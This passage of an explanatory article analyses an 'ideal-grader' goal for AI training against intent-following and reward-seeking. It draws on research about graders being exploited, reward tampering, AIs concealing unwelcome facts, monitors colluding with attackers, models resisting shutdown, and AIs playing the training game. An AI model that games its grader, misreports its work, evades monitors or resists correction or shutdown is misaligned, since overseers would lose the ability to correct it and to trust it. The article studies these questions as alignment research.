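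2. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, then whom the next would choose, and so on for a long time.
3. The AI picks its present action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it.

At each link, the person choosing needs only honest answers to simple questions about what has happened to the candidates. The AI also doesn't have to predict the last person's opinions in detail. It can be fairly sure that future people will want to have been kept safe and to have plenty of options, and can act on that while they work out the rest.

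The last person in the chain is a kind of ideal judge, but people in the chain can change their values at every link. This makes the proposal more like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition than like the ideal grade, and means that small errors could build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this and argue that people already take this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

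Manipulation is harder to deal with, because the AI could change the people who will later judge its work. The appendix's remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI can't raise a future's score by making the people in it easy to please.

Simple questions would fail to uncover some kinds of manipulation. Suppose you see a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You might have eaten and slept well the whole time, so an honest reporter would have nothing alarming to report. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many versions of you who saw different advertisements. If only one of them cares about paperclips, that version's opinion should count for little.

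But an unusual version isn't always the manipulated one. Suppose most possible mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, and ordinary air is one of the few that wouldn't. An average over all the mixtures would then mostly reflect people who had gone mad. The proposed correction gives more weight to conditions similar to the ones humans are adapted to, so the AI has to judge which conditions those are.

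## Whether the AI would exploit the imagined grader's mistakes

An AI that aims at a grade may look for plans that its grader would overrate. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in two 2022 essays that this happens even when the AI only imagines the grader. If he is right, the ideal-grader goal could be dangerous even if the AI never tampers with anything.

### Turner's argument

Turner divides an AI's decisions between an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which evaluates them. Suppose the developers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The argument then has four steps:

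1. The actor wants its plan to get the highest possible evaluation. It cares about diamonds only because plans that produce them sometimes get high evaluations.
2. Any grader that people could realistically specify will overrate some plans.
3. The more plans the actor considers, the more of these it will find, and the more overrated its favourite is likely to be.
4. A capable enough actor will therefore choose a plan with a superb evaluation, which may produce no diamonds at all.

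He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would evaluate as hard work. At first, both versions of the boy study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the boy who cares about her evaluations notices that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. If he becomes much cleverer, he may find that drawing certain squiggles on a blackboard with his head tilted makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for squiggles that produce a high rating.

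Turner's argument applies to an AI that wants the evaluation itself, even if the grader doesn't exist. The evaluation could be the output of a mathematical function, or the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner doesn't object to using grades in training, and his argument doesn't apply if that training produces an AI that cares about diamonds.

He applies the argument to approval-directed agents, at least when they can choose among actions as varied as three-paragraph texts. He expects the problem to be mild when there are only a few possible actions. He also applies the argument to AIs that maximise the evaluations of an idealized judge, such as a simulation of humanity's extrapolated volition. The ideal-grader goal fits that description.

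Turner made an exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic version of humanity would recommend, runs it and shuts down. A commenter replied that an idealized judge could get the same result by giving that plan a 1 and every other plan a 0. Turner accepted this if the judge only had to match the text of the plan. But he thought the judge would probably have to check that the program really was the one humanity would recommend, and a dangerous program might pass the check.

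### What the alternative would be

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the goal misgeneralization experiments, agreed that an AI might exploit its grader but asked what developers should do instead. Trying to give an AI the right values directly can go wrong too. The mother might accidentally raise a boy who values difficult work, so he keeps enrolling in harder courses and his grades get worse. Or developers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the AI for it, and end up with an AI that values pictures.

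Charles Foster defended Turner by arguing that developers have more to get right if the AI values evaluations. To get diamonds from an AI that values diamonds, they only have to instil that value. If it values evaluations instead, they have to instil that desire and also find a grader that the AI can't exploit. Shah replied that both difficulties arise because people can't accurately evaluate the AI's plans. If they could, they would know which behaviour to reward and would also have a grader that was hard to fool. He added that a grader can make errors as long as the AI can't exploit them, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

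Foster's count seems right if developers already know what they want. If they don't, Shah thinks a grader has an advantage, because it can favour plans that help people decide. By the end of the exchange, Foster still found direct values more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious.

They also discussed whether such an AI would be working against itself. Turner thinks it is foolish to build a system in which the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked. Shah pointed out that an AI with no standard beyond its grader's can't regard the grader as mistaken, so it isn't defeating its own purposes by choosing the squiggles. Foster conceded this. It doesn't help the developers much, though, since such an AI would have no reason to stop choosing the squiggles.

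Shah argued that an AI that can reflect on whether an evaluation is mistaken may try to avoid errors in its grader, just as an AI that values diamonds would try not to fool itself about diamonds. Whether an AI with the ideal-grader goal would do this depends on whether it wants a high grade from the ideal grader or only a high estimate of its own for that grade.

### The ideal grade and the AI's estimate of it

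Suppose an AI discovers that its model of the grader assigns 0.99 to any plan containing one odd sentence. An AI that wants a high estimate would add the sentence, while an AI that wants a high grade from the ideal grader would ask whether a fully informed grader would care about the sentence, conclude that it wouldn't, and treat the 0.99 as an error in the model. The second AI can still be wrong about what that grader would reward, but it has a reason to find out.

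Foster drew a similar distinction. He would no longer say that an actor was optimising the grader's output if it wanted the score that its plan's real outcome deserves, rather than the score the grader predicts. Turner's first step therefore applies fully only to an AI that wants its own estimate to be high. Training might produce that AI instead of one that wants the deserved score, because the two would often act alike.

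A fully informed grader makes no factual errors by definition, so it can't mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one. That leaves three ways for an AI to end up with an overrated plan: its model of the grader may be wrong, the grader may have flawed values, or an argument may mislead even a fully informed grader.

### Errors in the AI's model of the grader

An AI can choose overrated plans without wanting to. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who takes uncertain estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is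 0.85 on average.

The same calculation works for ideal grades. Suppose an AI compares *n* plans with the same ideal grade, and its estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation *s*. The best-looking plan is then overrated on average by *s* times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for this maximum that works for *n* up to 100 million:

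(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>

This gives the following results:

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan | If *s* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9*s* | 0.24 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.7*s* | 0.28 |

In the billing program example, suppose the AI knows that the proper fix would get an ideal grade of 0.9. It also considers many elaborate redesigns, each of which would really get 0.7, and its estimates for these have an *s* of 0.05. If it considers 1,000 redesigns, the highest estimate will average 0.86, so the AI will usually choose the proper fix. If it considers a million, the highest estimate will average 0.94, so the AI will usually choose a redesign and get 0.7 instead of 0.9.

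However, the overrating grows slowly as the AI considers more plans. Going from 1,000 plans to a million adds only about 1.6*s*, so halving the errors would reduce the overrating more than going back to 1,000 plans.

### What reduces the overrating

Because real plans differ in quality, a wide search finds plans that are better as well as plans that merely look better, and errors alone are less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulation results in their original paper, but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

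An AI can also allow for the bias. *The optimizer’s curse (2026)*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which amounts to pulling each estimate towards what is typical for plans of its kind. Suppose the redesigns' true grades are also normally distributed, with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. The corrected estimate is then:

*m* + (estimate − *m*) × *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²).

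Let *m* be 0.7, *t* be 0.025 and *s* be 0.05, so the correction keeps only a fifth of the difference from the mean. Among a million redesigns, the best-looking one now gets an estimate of about 0.97 on average, because real differences in quality add to the spread. Its corrected estimate is 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.75, which is also the redesign's true grade on average. The AI therefore keeps the proper fix.

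This correction works only if the AI knows roughly how large its errors are. Turner quotes a warning from Arbital that a very wide search will find any large flaws in the correction. Suppose that for one plan in 100,000, the AI's estimate is far too high but the AI thinks it is precise, and so barely corrects it. If the AI considers 1,000 plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding at least one like this, but if it considers a million, it almost certainly will. The squiggles on the blackboard are closer to this kind of error than to ordinary noise.

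Errors shared between plans usually matter less than independent ones. Overrating every redesign by 0.1 doesn't affect which redesign the AI prefers. More generally, if every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the overrating caused by picking the highest estimate is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 4.9*s* to about 2.4*s* among a million plans. But errors shared by only one kind of plan can distort the choice between kinds. If the AI overrates all redesigns and no simple fixes, it will favour redesigns even when it compares only two plans.

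The AI might not search so widely. Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is thinking of sensible ones. One commenter compared two ways of getting a language model to write 600 tokens in praise of a company. Ordinary sampling would probably produce a reasonable essay, while searching for the text with the highest score would probably produce "good good good" over and over. Sampling one plan from a language model is therefore much safer than picking the best of a million.

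But Shah pointed out that a small search is only as safe as the process that suggests the plans. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that people search fairly little and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might have similar accidents. Turner replied that people often fall for such ideas because someone else has designed them to be persuasive, though he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought.

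An AI that wants the ideal grade also has a reason to ask people about its favourite plan before carrying it out. The AI picked the plan partly because its own estimate was too high, but a reviewer's opinion was not selected for being high. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, the review will often expose the overestimate. In the billing example, a programmer would probably rate the winning redesign at about 0.7. The check is weaker if the AI learned its model of the grader from people like the reviewer, because the reviewer may then overrate the same plans.

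### Flaws in the grader's values

A grader can know everything about a plan and still like it for a bad reason. Better information would correct the mother if she thinks her son learns more near the gym teacher, but not if she simply enjoys plans that involve the gym teacher. The ideal grade is based on the grader's existing values, so in that case the AI would be right to expect a higher grade for those plans.

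A small bias in the grader can become a large problem when the AI searches through many options. Suppose a rubric asks for good career advice, and the grader slightly favours ambition. If the AI is choosing between three ordinary careers, this bias will rarely change which one it picks. If it can invent a million career plans, it may find one so ambitious that the grader rates it very highly, even though almost no school-leaver should attempt it. The AI has predicted the grader's rating correctly, so a statistical correction doesn't help, and more accurate predictions would only make the AI more certain of its choice.

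Directly instilled values can fail in the same way as aiming at grades, as Shah's example of the boy who takes harder and harder courses shows. A precise rubric leaves less room for this failure. For example, a grader has fewer chances to reward the wrong thing when checking a bill's total than when judging career advice. Asking several graders with different quirks would also help, although Turner objects that the AI would still look for plans that trick them all.

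### Arguments that mislead an informed mind

Turner imagines people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. There are so many possible plans that he expects at least one to impair their thinking and make them write down a huge number. Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error instead of a score. Turner thought even this procedure would fail unless it was perfectly robust.

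An ideal grader has some protection that these people lack. If an AI has searched a million arguments for the one that best defends its plan, a fully informed grader knows this and should trust the argument less than if someone had offered it after a minute's thought. The grader could also mark the plan down for containing manipulative text. But even a grader who knows that an argument is probably a trick may not find the mistake in it, and might still be convinced.

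We could define an ideal grader as one that reasons well enough never to fall for a bad argument. The AI couldn't fool such a grader, but it would have to predict how the grader would respond, and it has learned about reasoning largely from people, who do fall for bad arguments. If it models the ideal grader as a very well-informed person, it may expect full marks for an argument that would only fool a person. The AI would have a reason to correct this error in its model of the grader, but not to correct flaws in the grader's values.

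## Intent-following, reward-seeking or neither

On well-graded work, an AI with the ideal-grader goal may do the same things as an intent-following AI or a reward-seeking one. Five situations help tell them apart. The predictions for the ideal-grader goal follow from its definition rather than experiments, and they assume a rubric that asks for good, honest work but doesn't mention orders to stop.

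| Situation | Intent-following | Reward-seeking | Ideal-grader goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers really give the AI control of its reward | Leaves the reward alone | Sets it to the maximum, if it believes the offer | Leaves the reward alone |
| Nobody grades the work | Works as usual | Works as if in training, or slacks off | Works as usual |
| Developers may correct grades later | Does what they meant | Cheats less as corrections become likelier | Does what an accurate correction would reward |
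| The AI knows something its overseer won't like | Tells the overseer | Tells if it expects telling to pay | Tells, if it imagines the grader as an adviser |
| A mistaken overseer orders the AI to stop | Stops and explains | Stops if disobeying would cost more reward | Depends on how the grader would mark disobedience |

### An offer of maximum reward

Redwood Research describes an experiment called an "honest test". Developers put an AI in an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it fully controls its weights and training there, and see what it does. An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it realises that the developers will then decide not to use it, because that would happen after the episode.

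The AI has to believe the offer, though. Suppose it can do an ordinary task for an expected reward of 0.6 or set its reward to 1. It thinks the offer is real with probability *c*, and expects the developers to step in and give it 0 if it isn't. Setting the reward has an expected reward of *c*, so the AI does it only if *c* is above 0.6. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to believe them, but Redwood Research warns that both may fail. If developers train the AI not to take the reward, it may learn to disbelieve the tests.

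An AI with the ideal-grader goal doesn't care about *c*, because changing a stored number wouldn't make a fully informed grader think better of its work. It would refuse the reward, but so would an intent-following AI. An AI that aims at the actual grade would also refuse, since that grade excludes tampering by definition. Redwood Research adds that an AI that wanted to stay in use would refuse so as not to be noticed. Refusing is therefore evidence against one kind of reward-seeking, but little evidence of which other goal the AI has.

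The prediction could change if the AI could also rewrite the rubric. An AI that aims at the grade it would get under whatever rubric is in force could write one that gives everything full marks, and even an ideal grader would have to apply it. The AI would gain nothing from this if it aimed at the grade it would get under its original rubric. Training with a fixed rubric would reward both versions of the goal equally.

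### Work that nobody grades

It's unclear what a reward-seeker does when there is no reward to get. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds. A "conditioning" reward-seeker acts as though it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning reward-seeker gives reward less weight as it seems less likely to be in training, so its other motives matter more.

Suppose an AI summarises contracts. Checking a summary against the contract raises its grade by 0.2, but the AI slightly prefers to finish quickly, so skipping the check is worth 0.01 to it. If the AI thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will grade the summary, a non-conditioning reward-seeker values the check at 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 and skips it. A conditioning reward-seeker considers only the case where the summary is graded, so it still values the check at 0.2 and does it. Training should favour conditioning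 to some extent, because an AI that slacks off when it wrongly thinks training has ended will lose reward. But Redwood Research notes that this pressure may be weak if the AI was never as sure during training that training had ended as it is in real use.

An AI with the ideal-grader goal also values the check at 0.2, whether or not anyone will grade the summary. This is a clear advantage over reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that even if training had a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model could generalise badly to situations without grading.

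The ideal-grader goal still needs a rubric, however. Suppose the company asks the same AI to negotiate the price of office furniture, and the AI's training rubric rewards complete and open answers. An intent-following AI would realise that the company doesn't want the seller to know its maximum price. An AI with the ideal-grader goal would realise this too if it imagined a grader who adapted the rubric to the developers' purposes. If it imagined a grader who applied the rubric strictly, it might tell the seller the maximum price.

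### Grades that developers may correct

In the billing example, suppose the developers have locked the test log, and that with probability *k* they check the work a month later and replace its grade with an accurate one. Special-casing the tests gets 0.9 at first and 0.1 after a correction. The fix with an unrequested rewrite gets 0.7 at first and 1.0 after a correction. The expected final grades are:

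- special-casing: 0.9 − 0.8*k*
- fix with rewrite: 0.7 + 0.3*k*

A reward-seeker that cares about the final grade switches to the fix when *k* is above 2/11, or about 18%. One that cares only about the current episode, which may end before the check, has no reason to switch. Expecting corrections can therefore change a reward-seeker's behaviour, apart from how the corrections shape training.

The AI with the ideal-grader goal chooses the fix that includes the rewrite, whatever *k* is. If corrections were certain and accurate, a patient reward-seeker would make the same choice. Only the intent-following AI would leave the neighbouring code alone. An accurate correction could also take the outcome into account, and then an AI that imagines a grader with hindsight might gamble, as it did when it skipped the database backup.

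The prospect of a later reward can also make a reward-seeker behave worse. Redwood Research imagines an AI that monitors another AI for attacks. The attacker might persuade the monitor to keep quiet by promising to reward it retroactively after taking over. One precaution would be to delete the monitor's records so that nobody could use them to reward it later. An AI with the ideal-grader goal shouldn't be tempted by the promise, because the attacker's reward isn't the grade an informed grader would give under the developers' rubric.

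### A fact the overseer won't like

Suppose the AI discovers that a change its overseer made has caused the billing program to overcharge customers. Reporting this would irritate the overseer and lower the AI's reward by 0.2. Hiding it would lower the reward by 0.8 if someone found out. A reward-seeker reports the mistake only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that one model's honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded.

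Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking monitor to report an attack as long as the developers could recognise it. If an attack is too subtle for them to recognise even after careful inspection, the monitor may expect no reward for reporting it and say nothing. A monitor with the ideal-grader goal would report it, because a fully informed grader would know that the attack was real. That would be valuable, since developers most need help with the attacks they can't recognise themselves. However, the monitor would report such attacks only if it imagines the grader as an adviser.

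The unwelcome fact might also be that the rubric is wrong. An intent-following AI would tell the developers that their rubric rewards rewrites they don't want. If an AI with the ideal-grader goal told them, they would probably stop it from making rewrites, and its grade under the old rubric would fall from 1.0 to 0.9 on every similar task. If it cares about those future grades, it has a reason to keep quiet. If it cares only about its current task, telling them wouldn't lower its grade, but might not raise it either. So the AI could report every fault in the billing program and still not mention the fault in its own rubric.

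### A mistaken order to stop

Now suppose the AI is closing a security hole in the billing program. The overseer sees a sudden rise in errors and orders the AI to stop. The errors come from an unrelated program, and stopping will leave the hole open overnight.

An intent-following AI should stop and explain the mistake if its developers want it to obey such orders even when the orders are wrong. They probably do, because an order that works only when the AI agrees with it offers little protection. But an AI can misread an order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When researchers at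 DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, so the models may have been trying to finish the task they thought people wanted.

A reward-seeker told to stop will do so if disobeying would lose it more reward than finishing its task would bring. If it can control its reward, it has little reason to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal model in which shutting down brings a reward of 0 forever, while a "rewire" action replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. An agent that simply maximises expected reward would rewire instead of shutting down.

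An AI with the ideal-grader goal is harder to predict. The main formal work on how it would behave is about an AI that wants what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once without consulting the person who oversees it, tell that person its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

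A rational person lets the robot go ahead only if the action is good for her. Waiting for her decision therefore prevents bad actions without blocking good ones, so it is never worse than acting at once. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice matters because it gives the robot information about the action. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but it would be no more likely to stop a bad action than a good one.

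The same reasoning applies to the ideal-grader goal if we replace what is good for the person with the ideal grade. Suppose an action has an ideal grade of +0.6 with probability 0.7 and −0.8 with probability 0.3, and that stopping gets 0. The real overseer allows good actions 40% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The AI's options are then worth:

| Option | Expected ideal grade |
|---|---|
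| Act at once | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Defer to the real overseer | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.144 |

The AI would defer to a perfect judge, but it would override the real overseer to gain 0.036, because the overseer stops 60% of good actions as well as 90% of bad ones. If the overseer stopped only 50% of good actions and still stopped 90% of bad ones, deferring would be worth 0.186 and the AI would wait.

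Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding people is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

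If the ideal grader deducts more than 0.036 for overriding people, the AI would wait for the overseer's decision. Making it obey an order to stop would take a slightly larger deduction. The overseer stops 60% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, so the order lowers the probability that the action is good from 70% to about 61%, and going ahead is still worth about 0.052 before the deduction. With a deduction of 0.04, the AI would therefore wait for the decision and then ignore an order to stop.

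The AI's knowledge matters even more. If it is certain the action is good, acting gets 0.6 and deferring gets only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the deduction needed to make it wait is 0.36, ten times as much as before.

An AI that knows more than its overseer may also have less to learn from the overseer's decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study games in which both sides have private information. In one, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system her computer runs. The AI knows which version the deletion program suits. Running the program brings these payoffs, while not running it brings 0:

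| Person's system | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes only on version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about the version 2 program and runs the version 1 program without asking, since a mistake there lowers the payoff only slightly. So even when the person is perfectly rational, the AI does best by sometimes acting without asking her.

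Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. They also find that telling the person more can make the AI defer less. An AI that has read all its overseer's messages and logs may therefore have no reason to defer to the overseer, unless the ideal grader values deference in itself.

### When the AI has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Yudkowsky develops this difficulty in *updated deference* as the problem of "fully updated deference".

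An AI that is uncertain about its ideal target, and believes that people know something about that target, may have a reason to let them shut it down. But it would usually do better to stay on, learn about the target by observing them, and pursue the target itself. Once it had learned everything it could, it would have no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being shut down now.

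In the numerical example, an AI that could stay on and find out for certain whether the action was good would act if it was and stop if it wasn't. Its expected grade would be 0.42, the same as for deferring to a perfect judge and nearly three times that for deferring to the real one.

Making the AI permanently uncertain wouldn't help, because if it expected to learn nothing more, it would act on the average of the possibilities it still considered. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a related effect in simulations where a robot learned a person's preferences from her orders. The robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

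Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down and remind it that it doesn't yet know the colour, it asks them, learns that it's red, and carries on with red paperclips. An AI rewriting the billing program might similarly ask what its overseer means by good code, learn that the overseer likes short functions, and go on rewriting code that nobody wants it to touch.

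Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replied that this assumes an AI that has ruled out what people really want. A well-designed AI would start with a wide range of possibilities, so it would keep asking permission and acting cautiously while it learned. Even if its final idea of people's values were 0.1% off, he argued, people would probably be far better off than if they had pursued those values without help. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it expects that searching further won't be worthwhile, and that it might still be far from the truth at that point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

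How well each argument applies to the ideal-grader goal depends on which mistake the AI makes. If it has misunderstood what an ideal grader would reward, Russell's reply has some force, because the AI wants to find out and its overseer may know. But if the rubric itself is wrong, the AI can know what the grader would reward and still do something the developers don't want. Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger here, because further evidence about the grade won't make the AI stop unless stopping would earn a better grade.

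### Why an informed grader might reward obedience

A fully informed grader would know that overseers often can't distinguish an AI that disobeys only when it is right from one that merely thinks it is right. If people couldn't rely on either AI to stop when told, they might have to give both less to do. A grader who values useful work could therefore mark disobedience down even when the order is a mistake. For a similar reason, Christiano suggests that an overseer should sometimes insist on being asked, even when the AI already knows the answer.

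The grader would also know that the AI's estimates can be wrong. Suppose the AI thinks its action has a 70% chance of being good, but the true chance is 40%. Acting is worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.24, and deferring is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.048. Compared with deferring, the AI loses 0.288 by overriding the overseer instead of gaining 0.036. If it makes this error more than one time in nine, overriding is worse than deferring on average.

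This is a good reason for a grader to reward obedience as a policy, but a weaker one if the grader judges each action separately, knowing all the facts. That grader knows that the security fix was safe and the order was a mistake, so it may give full marks for carrying on. The AI's behaviour therefore depends on whether the ideal grader judges the action in hindsight, by what the AI could have known, or by how the AI should behave in general. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by stating in the rubric that the AI must obey orders to stop.

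One well-known argument that AIs will resist shutdown also doesn't apply if the ideal grader cares about obedience. Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. One assumption is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only because of the consequences. An AI whose ideal grade falls when it interferes also cares about the interference itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

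Thorstad makes a related point using the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. Its general preference for eating it doesn't settle what it prefers after that request. Similarly, an AI could generally prefer to finish its task, but prefer to stop once someone tells it to. Thorstad also argues that an AI may have goals, such as respecting people's preferences, that could outweigh what it gains by staying on.

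### Control that depends on the AI's model of the grader

Even if an ideal grader would reward obedience, the AI will obey only if it expects a large enough deduction for disobeying. In the numerical example, an AI that thinks the deduction is 0.03 will disobey even if the true deduction is 0.1. A fixed deduction also becomes too small when more is at stake. If every grade in the example were ten times larger, the AI would wait only if it expected a deduction of more than 0.36. A rubric could avoid this by giving any disobedience the lowest possible grade, but the AI would still have to decide what counts as disobedience. It might finish the job before the order arrived, or hide whatever would have prompted the order, and count neither as disobedience.

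Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a wrong model can remove a robot's reason to obey. The robot tries to serve a person, but there is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In half of those cases, it mistakes a loss of 50 for a gain of 54. The person tells it to shut down, but the robot expects a large gain and carries on. As a result, she loses 2.5 on average, more than the 2 she could gain in the best case. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey, she can expect to gain 0.9, though a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid the situations in which she can give the order.

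A robot's model of a person can also be wrong because it leaves out something she cares about. Milli and colleagues found that this makes the robot obey her less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models may be wrong. Other guarantees also depend on strong conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI that is learning what a person wants will shut down appropriately if, among other things, the person never orders an unneeded shutdown, which rules out the case of a mistaken overseer.

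Developers could instead try to secure obedience separately from the AI's other goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to AIs that already try to optimise what a person wants, and proposes a method for making AIs accept changes whatever their goals are. However, Thorstad argues that many technical solutions to the shutdown problem make AIs considerably less useful.

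An informed grader probably would reward obedience in most cases, especially if the rubric asked for it. But developers most need an AI to stop when its model of what they want is wrong, and its model of the ideal grader may then be wrong too. Relying on the ideal-grader goal alone for control would therefore be unwise.

### Which goal it resembles

The ideal-grader goal most resembles intent-following when the rubric covers what the developers want, including obeying orders to stop, when the AI imagines the grader as an adviser to the real overseer, and when its model of the grader is roughly right. Such an AI would usually do what the developers meant in all five situations, although it might never think about their intentions.

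The goal resembles reward-seeking when the real grader is nearly ideal and nobody can tamper with the reward. It also resembles reward-seeking if the AI can't imagine a better grader than the one it has met, because the AI will expect an ideal grader to make the same mistakes.

Aiming at what an ideal grader would reward resembles neither intent-following nor reward-seeking when the AI understands the ideal grader well but the rubric leaves out something important. Such an AI could turn down unearned reward, work carefully when nobody is checking, and tell its overseer about an embarrassing mistake. It could then ignore an order to stop rewriting code, because it knows that an ideal grader applying the rubric would approve of the rewrite.

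## Whether training would produce such a goal

An AI with the ideal-grader goal misses out on reward whenever its real grader makes a mistake that the AI could have exploited. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so it might never produce the goal, or might gradually remove it later.

### Why exploiting a grader pays

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains an AI on a huge range of tasks, largely using people's ratings, until it can do scientific research by itself. By then, the AI understands how its training works and knows a lot about the people who rate it.

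Those people make predictable mistakes. They mark down true answers that they think are false, they favour an AI that seems kind and hard-working, and they underrate harms that are rare or thinly spread. Cotra suggests that an AI trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have received more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by announcing it. She expects modern developers to have blind spots too. Wherever they do, an AI gets more reward by playing the training game than by doing what the developers intended.

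Cotra compares the training game with straightforward honesty, but her argument also applies to the ideal-grader goal. If the Church's rubric rewarded true answers, a fully informed scholar would give the discovery full marks, so an AI with this goal would announce it and lose reward. An AI playing the training game can be honest whenever honesty earns the most reward, so a few exploitable situations are enough for it to earn more overall. If developers removed all of them, the two strategies would earn the same reward, which still wouldn't favour the ideal-grader goal.

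### Better graders and later corrections

Developers could try to teach the AI to expect a better-informed grader than the people it is talking to. For example, twelve-year-olds could grade how honestly it answers nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds could grade its answers to twelve-year-olds, and so on. After enough steps, the AI might learn that its grader always knows more than the person it is talking to, and start aiming at what a fully informed grader would reward.

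Cotra discusses a scheme like this in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a companion to her essay. She replies that the AI would know the developers can't keep finding better-informed people, so it could act as if the best-informed and most thoughtful people they could employ were grading every episode. That policy works as well as the ideal-grader goal at every step except the last, where it does better because even those people make mistakes. Hiring only the most brilliant scholars of the age wouldn't have made the Church's AI completely honest. Christiano and colleagues' reporter could likewise copy the best-taught person available instead of reporting what the predictor knew.

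Asking for better behaviour may not help either. If developers tell the AI to act as a very wise person with its knowledge would, Cotra expects it to act as ordinary people imagine such a person would, because ordinary people are still doing the grading. She also doubts that using many different graders would make their errors cancel out, since the AI could look for clues about who was grading it and flattery works on almost everyone.

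Developers could also lower a grade retroactively when they discover that the AI cheated. Cotra thinks this would teach the AI to aim at the final recorded reward, meaning the number that stands after all revisions. It would avoid cheating that somebody might uncover later, but would still cheat in other cases. For example, it might find a security flaw that it could recognise only because it understood computer hardware better than anyone at the company. It could safely use the flaw to edit its reward, because nobody there would have known enough to plant the flaw as a trap.

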